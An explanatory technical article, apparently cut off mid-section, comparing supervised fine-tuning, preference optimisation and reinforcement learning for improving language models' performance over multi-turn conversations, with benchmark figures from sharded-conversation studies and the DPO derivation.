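# Fine-tuning language models for multi-turn dialogue: supervised, preference-based and reinforcement-learning approaches compared

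## How a chat model handles a conversation, and how its performance falls over several turns

Fine-tuning for multi-turn dialogue is further training that aims to make a language model answer well over a whole conversation, not only when the user puts everything into one message. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Most people who use them start with a rough request, read the reply, and then add the details they forgot. Chat models do worse, often much worse, at a task given this way than at the same task written out in one message. Since 2025, a fair amount of research has gone into measuring this loss and into training methods that might remove it.

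### From transcript to reply

A chat model usually keeps no memory between messages. Each time the user writes something, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into a single text. This text starts with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, followed by the user's and model's messages in order. Special markers show where each message begins and who wrote it, and a final marker opens the model's next reply. The model then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a marker for the end of the message.

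At the next turn the procedure starts again with a longer transcript. A *turn* here means one message from the user together with the model's reply to it, and the *conversation history* means all the earlier user messages and model replies, which the model reads again before each new reply. (Servers usually store intermediate results for the old part of the transcript. That saves time, but it does not change what the model has to go on.)

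Each reply a chat model writes becomes part of its input at every later turn. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this loop as its starting point. If the model fills a gap in the request with a guess, the guess stays in the transcript next to the user's real requirements. The role markers show that the model wrote it, but not that it was a guess.

Chat models learn how to reply mainly in *post-training*, the stage that follows their initial training on huge amounts of text. Three methods matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce given example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifts the model towards the preferred reply in each pair, without a separate model to score them. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model generate replies, scores them, and shifts the model towards those that scored well. All three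 can work on conversations of any length. However, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), the prize committee of a large machine-learning conference, describe most training data as plain text completion or single-turn exchanges, and actual use as inherently multi-turn (*Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

### The conversation as a decision process

It helps to write the conversation down in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, because the three methods differ in which parts of it they touch. Call the user's messages u₁, u₂, … and the model's replies a₁, a₂, …. At turn t:

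- The *state* is the history together with the newest user message, hₜ = (u₁, a₁, …, uₜ).
- The *action* is the whole reply aₜ. The *policy* π(aₜ | hₜ) is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the history.
- The *transition* is the user's next message, which turns the state into hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁).
- The *reward* is a score. It may come after every reply or only once, at the end.

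The probability of a whole conversation of n turns is then a product:

p(u₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · p(u₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ)

With a single turn, only the first two factors remain. The user's message does not depend on the model, so a fixed set of prompts can represent the model's inputs. Over several turns, the policy contributes one factor per turn, and every factor after the first reply depends on what the model has already written. Changing the policy therefore changes the conversation histories it later receives, including ones that no training example covered.

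Rewards also become harder to use. If only the last answer is scored, the training method has to determine how much of that score to credit to each earlier reply. The state contains only what the user has said so far, not what the user still has in mind. A reply that asks a question or waits may be the best action even if it earns no reward at its own turn, because it leads to a better state. Training that rewards a model for answering each message as fully as possible does little to teach this.

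### Cutting a task into pieces

Most of the later work builds on a measurement from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took tasks from existing single-turn benchmarks and cut each instruction into small pieces called shards. The first shard always gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds one detail. The order of these later shards must not matter. A language model proposed the cuts and the new wording. To check that nothing was lost, the researchers ran each task ten times in its original form, ten times with the shards joined together and ten times with the joined shards shuffled. They discarded any task where either joined version scored below 80 per cent of the original, and two of them reviewed the remaining tasks.

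The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a school maths problem to show how a problem is split into shards. The pupil has to work out how many hours Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The five shards are the question, Jay's preparation for a snowball fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and, last, the melting.

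Suppose the messages arrive in that order. After the fourth, the model has a rate and a target, so it can reasonably answer 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message adds that two snowballs melt every quarter of an hour, or 8 an hour. The pile therefore grows by 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, and the correct answer is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. To reach it, the model has to return to the rate and discard its earlier answer of 3 hours, which wouldn't be in its history if it had received the whole problem at once. It might instead try to adjust that answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours. The resulting total of 4.2 hours is wrong because it ignores the melting during the extra time.

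Laban and colleagues compare three main ways of presenting a task. In the FULL condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message, called the *full prompt*. In CONCAT, it gets the shards as bullet points in one message. In SHARDED, it gets at most one shard per turn, which makes a *sharded conversation*. CONCAT controls for the rewording of the instruction. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the drop must come from spreading the information over several turns.

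For most of the tasks, the sharded conversation is run by a *user simulator*, a small language model (GPT-4o-mini) that has all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far and rephrases it lightly. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulator can answer with the shard containing that fact. Another component sorts each of the tested model's replies into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and passes any attempted answer to the benchmark's own scoring program. The conversation stops when an answer is right or the shards run out. The model isn't told that more information is coming. When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt saying so, GPT-4o improved by only about one point.

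The scoring favours the sharded condition in one way, because the model gets credit for its best attempt in the whole conversation, even if that was a lucky early guess. On a five-shard task it may have five tries, while the full prompt allows one.

The tasks fall into six families, with 90 to 120 instructions in each. The researchers ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on every instruction in every condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The reported scores, averaged over the models, are as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100.

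| Task family | What the model must produce | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function that passes tests | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A database query that returns the right rows | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Correct calls to a set of software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | The number that solves a school word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-Text | A table caption close to human-written ones | 36 | 36 | 24 |
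| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

(Two models could not fit the Summary task into their input, so that row covers 13.)

### How large the fall is, and what kind of fall

The sharded score is lower than the full-prompt score in 87 of the 88 pairs of model and task, and practically equal to it in the other. The commonly quoted average fall of 39 per cent is a relative figure. It is calculated by dividing the sharded score by the full-prompt score for each model and task, averaging these ratios over each model's tasks, and then averaging over the 15 models, which gives 61 per cent. Each task has the same weight whatever its scale, so GPT-4.1's drop from 93 to 46 on Database counts about as much as its drop from 27 to 13 on Summary.

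The introduction to Laban and colleagues' paper reports averages of 90 on full prompts and 65 in sharded conversations, but the simple means of the scores in its results table are about 66 and 40. The gap is about 25 points in both cases, but the relative fall of 39 per cent, which matches the table, is the safer figure to use.

CONCAT scores average 95 per cent of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. It explains somewhat more for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku keep only 86 to 92 per cent of their FULL scores. This matters for experiments on training because most use small models with openly available weights, and a small model can lose some points on a sharded task just because the wording is unfamiliar.

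Running each instruction ten times also helps distinguish tasks a model always fails from tasks it fails only sometimes. A mean score of 60 over ten tasks can come from a model that always solves six of them and never the other four, or from one that solves nine of them about two times in three. Laban and colleagues therefore compute two more quantities for each instruction. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does in a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

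Aptitude falls by 15 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures) between full prompts and sharded conversations, while unreliability rises by 112 per cent, from an average of about 24 points to about 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores on good runs drop from 83 to 71, and scores on bad runs drop from 70 to 20. So the model mostly keeps its ability to solve the task but doesn't use it reliably. This is fairly good news for fixing the problem by training, since it should be easier to draw out an ability the model already has than to teach it a new one.

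Stronger models were more consistent when the full task came in one prompt, but all 15 models were similarly unreliable in sharded conversations, where the task is revealed over several turns. Extra reasoning before the answer did not help, as the two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, which gave them more room to make assumptions.

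Random token sampling does not fully explain the problem either. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should nearly always pick its most probable token. On full prompts, setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3. In sharded conversations, it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Generation is never perfectly repeatable in practice, and over several turns one different word early on is enough to change the course of the conversation.

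To test whether the loss depends on users revealing one fact at a time, the researchers took 31 instructions of exactly eight shards and regrouped them into one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two, and splitting further raised it much less. Most instructions have three to five shards, so these were harder than average, and the jump at two messages may overstate what happens with an ordinary request. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall, presumably because new sentences leave the old translation valid. The loss seems to need a task in which each new message can change the whole answer, as the melting does in the snowball problem.

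### Four behaviours in the logs

Laban and colleagues went through the conversations in search of causes and blame four behaviours.

Models attempt a full answer too early. On Code and Math, they averaged 31 points when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, they nearly always tried to answer at the first turn, which left too few later attempts for the same comparison.

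They also rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Answers get longer as the conversation goes on, and the last attempts are 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to the full prompt. Even correct programs are 27 per cent longer, perhaps because old assumptions remain in the code.

Third, models give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in the middle. This is clearest in the Summary task, where the documents arrive in batches. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of the citations are to documents from that turn, compared with 8 per cent each for documents from the second and third turns.

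Finally, the replies are too long. On five of the six tasks, all but Actions, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than those with the longest.

These findings are correlational. A model may answer early because the first shards happen to make the problem look complete, and long replies may be a symptom of confusion as much as a cause. Testing whether earlier replies lower performance requires editing them and rerunning the conversation, as Li and colleagues later did.

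It is also unclear how well simulated conversations represent real ones. Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because the simulated user never gives up or misunderstands, and always supplies everything in the end. That is plausible, though they did not test it with people. But a real user who sees "3 hours" might well object that the model has forgotten the melting, and the simulated user rarely made such pointed corrections. The tasks are all in English and all have answers that can be checked by a program or against a reference text, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as helping with a short story.

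### Measurements on newer models

The models in the original test date from 2024 and early 2025. Kamath and colleagues discussed this before giving the paper one of their two main awards, and concluded that its findings still applied to state-of-the-art models. Some direct evidence for that comes from a retest by Laban's team on the same six task families, described in a February 2026 news report, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent. Performance on Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent.

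Li and colleagues reported the most detailed newer figures in September 2026. They ran five models on 627 sharded instructions from the same six families and subtracted the SHARDED score from the FULL score, on a scale from 0 to 1, weighting each family equally.

| Model | Gap between FULL and SHARDED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
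| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

These are absolute differences, so .137 means 13.7 points out of 100 and cannot be compared with the 39 per cent. The protocols also differ, because Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and score only the final reply, while Laban and colleagues took the best attempt. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its gap was about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second, which shows how much such choices matter. It is fairer to compare models within the newer study, where the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna is about 30 per cent smaller than for GPT-4o. That is progress, but a loss of nearly 14 points is still large. The study ran only one conversation per model and instruction, so it cannot show whether the newer models have also become more consistent from one run to the next.

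Grok 4.5 had the highest full-prompt score of the five models, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less over several turns, so a high full-prompt score did not guarantee a small loss. The size of the loss depended about as much on the task as on the model. All five models had large losses on Actions and Database, and moderate, fairly similar losses on Data-to-Text. Losses were smallest on Summary and varied by model on Code and Math. A training method tested only on math problems may therefore look better or worse than it would on database queries, and the results could also depend on the model used.

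*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (late 2026) extends the sharded format, in which the model receives a question in pieces over several turns, to factual questions. It tests models with and without a search system that fetches documents for them. Without search, models did better with the full question than with the sharded one. Search improved the answers, but the full question still did better on average with every search method tested. Part of the reason is new to this setting, because splitting a question changes the search query and therefore which documents the system finds.

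*ToolTurns* (2026) gives some of the newest models access to software tools and tests them on an opening request and two follow-up requests that depend on the earlier dialogue. Scores on the second follow-up were 2 to 16 points lower than on the opening request. Opus 4.8 had the highest score on both, falling from 74.7 to 68.6. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it had the lowest opening score, 57.6. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up; similarly, GPT-4o's reliability fell sharply at the second message in the regrouping experiment. The comparison between turns is less reliable than in a sharded test, because the follow-ups are different requests that may be harder, and because the language model that graded the answers did not see the tool results from earlier requests.

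## Supervised fine-tuning on recorded and synthetic dialogues

The most direct way to improve a model's conversations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good ones. Most of the well-known datasets date from 2023, when developers needed them to turn raw language models into chat models. The scores of models trained on them are now outdated, but researchers still use the same training loss, which has the same weakness.

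### Which tokens count

The SFT loss for a dialogue of n turns is

L = − [ log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ) ]

where aₜ is again the model's reply at turn t and hₜ is everything before it. Each term is itself a sum over the tokens of the reply: the log-probability of the first token, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on what the model found unlikely.

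The sum excludes the user's tokens. The model reads them as part of hₜ but is not trained to produce them, since it will never have to write the user's side. Researchers call this *masking*. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), an early open chatbot, used it.

Masking leaves one choice open. A developer can train on every reply in a dialogue, or mask the earlier replies too and train only on the last. Suppose the snowball problem arrives in three messages. The model first offers a general formula, then hears the rate and answers 3 hours, and finally hears about the melting and arrives at 5. With made-up lengths, the count looks like this:

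| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Count when training on every reply | Count when training on the last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the question) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ (the formula) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| u₂ (the rate) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ (3 hours) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| u₃ (the melting) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ (5 hours) | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Training on every reply gives the model three replies to learn from in one pass over the transcript, but it also makes the premature answer of 3 hours more probable. Training on only the last reply leaves the wrong answer in the history, and the model learns to get from it to the right one. However, the model then doesn't learn from good early replies, such as a well-placed question. The better choice depends on whether the early replies are worth imitating, which in turn depends on who wrote them.

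### Where the dialogues come from

Vicuna's training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these, filtered out some bad ones and used the rest to train Meta's language model LLaMA. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Chat logs record real users, who leave things out and rely on the model to work out what they mean. However, LMSYS cut long conversations into segments to fit the model's 2,048-token limit, so a segment may lack the earlier messages in which the user explained the task. LMSYS tested Vicuna on 80 separate questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers, so the test did not measure how well Vicuna held a conversation.

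Chat logs are also hard to get in large numbers. So Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, connected two copies of ChatGPT, one of which played the user. Their dataset, UltraChat, has about 1.5 million dialogues with an average of 3.8 turns. The dialogues start from questions about the world, writing tasks or requests to work on an existing text. Because ChatGPT is trained as an assistant, the copy playing the user tended to slip back into that role when it saw only the conversation so far. The researchers added prompts that gave it a user's personality, and they filtered out excessive thanks.

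In *Parrot*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to play the user instead. They took the ShareGPT dialogues and reversed the loss mask, so that the model learned to predict only the user's tokens. The trained model, Parrot-Ask, then chatted with ChatGPT to produce 40,000 dialogues averaging 8.7 turns. To test this method, they trained one model on 20,000 original UltraChat dialogues and another on dialogues that Parrot-Ask and ChatGPT produced from the same opening messages. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the model trained on Parrot-Ask dialogues scored 6.33, compared with 6.09 for the model trained on the originals. With opening messages from ShareGPT, the scores were 6.70 and 6.47. The paper's text gives these gains as ten times larger than its table does. None of these models had gone through the round of DPO that completes the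 method.

The gains are small, and it isn't clear what caused them. Sun and colleagues credit the more human-like user messages. GPT-4 counted an average of 3.4 user messages per Parrot dialogue that make sense only in context, compared with 1.5 in UltraChat, but Parrot dialogues are also more than twice as long. Per turn, such messages make up about 39 per cent in Parrot and 38 per cent in UltraChat, compared with 69 per cent for the real users in ShareGPT. By this measure, Parrot's simulated user was no closer to a real one than UltraChat's, and the length of the dialogues may matter more. When the researchers trained on only the first turn of each Parrot dialogue, the score on an eight-turn version of MT-Bench fell from 6.56 to 5.90. This is consistent with an effect of length, although cutting the dialogues also removed most of the training text.

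In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) planned whole conversations in advance to keep them on topic. They defined nine types of intent, such as solving a problem or learning a subject, each with a typical course for the conversation. A large model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the user's questions for a dialogue first, and then all the replies in one pass. This produced about 15,000 dialogues. The table shows scores out of 10 on the multi-turn part of the MT-Eval benchmark for two base language models after training on different data.

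| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 4.38 |
| UltraChat | 6.65 | 6.85 |
| ShareGPT | 7.86 | 7.60 |
| ConsistentChat | 8.38 | 7.93 |

The judge here was the same Qwen model that wrote the ConsistentChat data, and may favour its own style. On a separate measure of consistency, with a Llama model as second judge, ConsistentChat's lead over ShareGPT was smaller. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.32 after fine-tuning on ConsistentChat and 7.10 after fine-tuning on ShareGPT. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version of the same model, scored 7.63.

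Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on low-consistency, randomly chosen and high-consistency ShareGPT dialogues. The multi-turn scores were 6.86, 7.81 and 8.03, so avoiding inconsistent dialogues mattered more than selecting highly consistent ones. Single-turn scores rose in the same order, which suggests that the inconsistent dialogues were worse training data in general.

Planning has a drawback for tasks that users describe over several messages. All the user's messages are written before the first reply, so no user in the data ever objects to a mistake. The model that wrote the replies could also see every later question, which a deployed model cannot. Training on such replies might encourage a model to guess confidently at details the user hasn't given yet, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

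### Keeping an instruction in force

Meta's researchers had already used SFT on a narrower problem in 2023. Their chat models would follow a standing instruction, such as to act as Napoleon, for a few turns and then forget it. The remedy in *Llama 2* (2023), which they called Ghost Attention, changes the training data rather than the model's design:

1. Take an existing dialogue and choose an instruction that should hold throughout.
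2. Attach the instruction to every user message.
3. Let the latest version of the chat model write a reply with these reminders in view.
4. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
5. Train the model on the result, with the loss set to zero for everything before the last reply.

The last step is needed because the earlier replies in the transcript may not fit the instruction, and training on them could do harm. The model thus learns to give the same replies without reminders that it would have given with them. The researchers reported that the model then followed instructions for more than 20 turns, up to the limit of its context window. It also followed an instruction to answer in haiku, which was not among the training instructions.

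Ghost Attention helps with information that comes first and stays valid. In a sharded task, the model must abandon its own answer of 3 hours, and training it to remember the opening message does not teach it to do that.

### When more training lowers the score

The same researchers got notably better results after they replaced millions of third-party examples with 27,540 of their own. In *ReSURE*, Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later measured how much damage public dialogue data can do to a finished chat model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained, further on each of six datasets. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench and an extended version of it.

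| Training data | MT-Bench, ordinary SFT | MT-Bench, ReSURE | Extended, ordinary SFT | Extended, ReSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13 | 7.13 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| M2Lingual | 7.21 | 7.16 | 6.65 | 6.71 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.97 | 7.29 | 5.99 | 6.76 |
| UltraChat | 6.68 | 7.32 | 6.22 | 6.76 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 | 7.83 | 5.80 | 6.83 |
| WildChat | 7.14 | 7.21 | 6.74 | 6.72 |
| OpenAssistant | 6.20 | 7.26 | 5.48 | 6.83 |

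Ordinary SFT on four of the six datasets, including ShareGPT and UltraChat, made the model worse. Chen and colleagues saw large gains from those two datasets, but they started from base models, which almost any dialogue data improves.

Du and colleagues also started with 20,000 ChatAlpaca dialogues and added 20,000 each from ShareGPT and OpenAssistant. With ordinary SFT, the extended score fell to 5.74 as the mix grew. They rated each addition lower in quality than the data before it, so the experiment shows that adding worse data doesn't help, but not that quantity itself does harm.

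ReSURE gives less weight to dialogues that seem unreliable. It groups training samples by how many turns deep they go, since later turns are harder, and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss in each group. If a sample's loss l exceeds τ = μ + σ, ReSURE treats the sample as unreliable and multiplies its loss by exp(−(l − τ)/τ), with a lower limit on this weight so that no sample drops out entirely. If μ is 1.0 and σ is 0.25, for example, a sample with a loss of 2.5 gets a weight of about 0.37. Unreliable samples do not update μ and σ. The weight applies to the whole sample, so one bad turn also reduces the influence of the good turns in the same sample.

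The weights probably don't explain most of the improvement. When Du and colleagues removed them and left the rest of the training unchanged, the scores fell only from 7.29 to 7.19 on MT-Bench and from 6.76 to 6.70 on the extended version, still far above the 5.99 for ordinary SFT on what appears to be the same data. Some other difference between the two training set-ups must account for the rest. Treating a high loss as a sign of bad data is also risky. A model that tends to stick to its answers may assign a low probability to a reply that abandons an earlier one, and ReSURE would then give less weight to an example the model needs.

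### Histories that another model wrote

Even when the recorded dialogues are clean, they differ from the conversations the model will have in use. The earlier replies in ShareGPT come from ChatGPT, but a model trained on them will have to continue from its own. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the histories in the training data and those the model meets later. The paper discusses preference methods that train on the last reply of a recorded dialogue, but SFT has the same problem. It minimises the average loss over histories from the dataset, which doesn't guarantee good replies to histories the model has helped to write. If the recorded replies are mostly right, the model rarely practises recovering from a mistake, and hardly ever from one of its own.

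Common tests can miss this. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes tests with conversations fixed in advance from tests in which the next message depends on the model's reply. It places most of the MT-Bench family in the first group.

The classical analysis comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the limit would be Tε. The extra factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at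 any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain.

A model that has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each turn, and never recovers once it does, will produce an average of 0.53 bad replies in a 10-turn conversation and 1.97 in a 20-turn conversation, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound describes a worst case, and dialogue fits its assumptions only loosely. Many different replies can be equally good, so a departure from the recorded one need not be a mistake, and a user can correct the model when it does go wrong. The jump at the second message in the regrouping experiment by Laban and colleagues doesn't look like slow accumulation either. The underlying mismatch still applies to dialogue, and it exists as soon as the model's input includes its own first reply.

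Imitation learning also has a standard remedy, DAgger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it and used it to teach programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. In DAgger, the program acts, an expert records the right action for each situation it reached, and training continues on the old and new data together. For dialogue, someone would have to write a good reply to every flawed history the model produces, and repeat this after each round of training.

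### Teaching a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the mismatch directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition maths problems twice. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error in its solution, whether or not there was one.

They tried two kinds of SFT. The first used the model's own two-attempt conversations, keeping only those in which it corrected a wrong answer. The second paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They also made a version of each that included pairs of right answers, to teach the model not to change a correct solution. The table gives percentages of all problems and includes SCoRe, the RL method they later developed.

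| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| … with right-to-right pairs added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on wrong-to-right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| … with right-to-right pairs added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

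Supervised fine-tuning mainly taught the model not to change correct answers to incorrect ones on its second attempt. It did very little to help the model fix incorrect answers, and in one case the second attempt never changed whether the answer was correct.

Kumar and colleagues then tracked the model during the wrong-to-right training. It corrected more and more of the original model's first attempts but became worse at correcting its own. This is a very mild form of covariate shift, since the training data came from the same model at an earlier stage. The pattern was similar for code. SFT on pairs raised the success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent, but when the model revised its own programs, the share of correct ones fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent.

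Fresh data from the current model can remove the mismatch, but Kumar and colleagues found that models still tended to repeat their first answer with few or no changes, which they call behaviour collapse. Ordinary RL over both attempts led to the same collapse, because on the training problems a model earns as much reward by giving its best possible answer first and leaving it unchanged as by learning to correct its answers.

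SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the improvement between them, which becomes a penalty if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing RL with SFT on successful corrections in the second stage lowered accuracy at the second attempt from 64.4 to 58.4 per cent, even though the data still came from the model itself.

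Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, and their prompt included an instruction to look for an error. When a user adds that the snowballs melt, the model has to detect without such an instruction that its earlier answer no longer holds.

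## Preference optimisation: from comparing single replies to comparing whole conversations

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model replies to imitate but has no direct way to mark a reply as one to avoid. Preference methods such as DPO can do this because each training example pairs a better reply, or whole conversation, with a worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO for a single reply to a single prompt. Most of the methods below try to extend that derivation to several turns, which is difficult because of one term in it.

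### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The older way to learn from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. DPO has the same goal but skips the reward model. Let h be the history and a the reply, as before, and let r(h, a) be the unknown reward behind people's choices.

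The goal is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(h, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp(r(h, a)/β) / Z(h)

Under the best policy, each reply's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(h) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two possible replies, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The products are 1.36 and 0.5, Z(h) is 1.86, and the new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. For real replies, Z(h) is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute.

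DPO avoids computing it by turning the solution around, so that the policy gives the reward:

r(h, a) = β log [π*(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)] + β log Z(h)

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer reply a⁺ to reply a⁻ at σ(r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Both replies answer the same history, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(h), and it cancels. In the example, the log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, exactly the difference in reward. The DPO loss for one pair is therefore

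L = − log σ( β log [π(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h)] − β log [π(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, it can fall even when the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

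### Training only the last reply

The simplest way to use DPO on a dialogue is to treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt. Gao and colleagues note that Rafailov's team did this with Anthropic's multi-turn dialogue data. The normaliser still cancels because both candidate replies follow the same history. Existing software also works without changes.

But this shortcut leaves the earlier replies untrained. In the snowball problem, the history might already contain the model's answer of 3 hours. A pair with 5 hours as the preferred last answer and 4.2 as the rejected one can then teach the model to discard its old result, but not to hold back the premature answer. Because the histories are recorded, the covariate shift described for SFT also applies.

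Within these limits, pairs can still target errors that only occur in conversation. For the second stage of Parrot, Sun and colleagues picked 10,000 user messages that make sense only in context, such as a question about "them", and had ChatGPT write three bad replies to each. ChatGPT wrote the first without the history and based the second on a guess at the missing context. For the third, it was given the history but told to pick out an irrelevant part and misread the question accordingly. Sun and colleagues then paired each bad reply with the normal one, which served as the preferred reply, to make 30,000 pairs.

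On MT-Bench, DPO on these pairs barely changed the first-turn score (7.15 to 7.18) but raised the second-turn score from 6.46 to 6.90, as one would expect from training aimed at the use of context. On the eight-turn version, the average for turns 3 to 5 rose from 6.51 to 7.06, but the average for turns 6 to 8 rose only from 6.63 to 6.72. Guessed context was the most useful kind of error on the two-turn test, where training on it alone scored 7.06, slightly above the 7.04 for all three kinds together. On the longer test, the full mixture did best. ChatGPT wrote all the bad replies as imitations of mistakes, so the model was not trained on its own.

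### Why the normaliser stops cancelling

To train the earlier replies as well, one can compare two whole conversations that start from the same message. It seems natural to replace the probability of a reply in the DPO loss with the probability of the whole conversation. Given the same history, the probability of a user's message doesn't depend on which model wrote the replies, so it is the same under π and π_ref and cancels in their ratio. This leaves the sum of the log-ratios of the model's own replies.

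The normaliser Z is the problem because it depends on the current state, as Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. Adding up a conversation's rewards turn by turn gives a total that contains β log Z(h₁) + β log Z(h₂) + … + β log Z(hₙ). Two conversations share only h₁, so the first term cancels when they are compared, but the later terms remain because the histories differ after the first reply.

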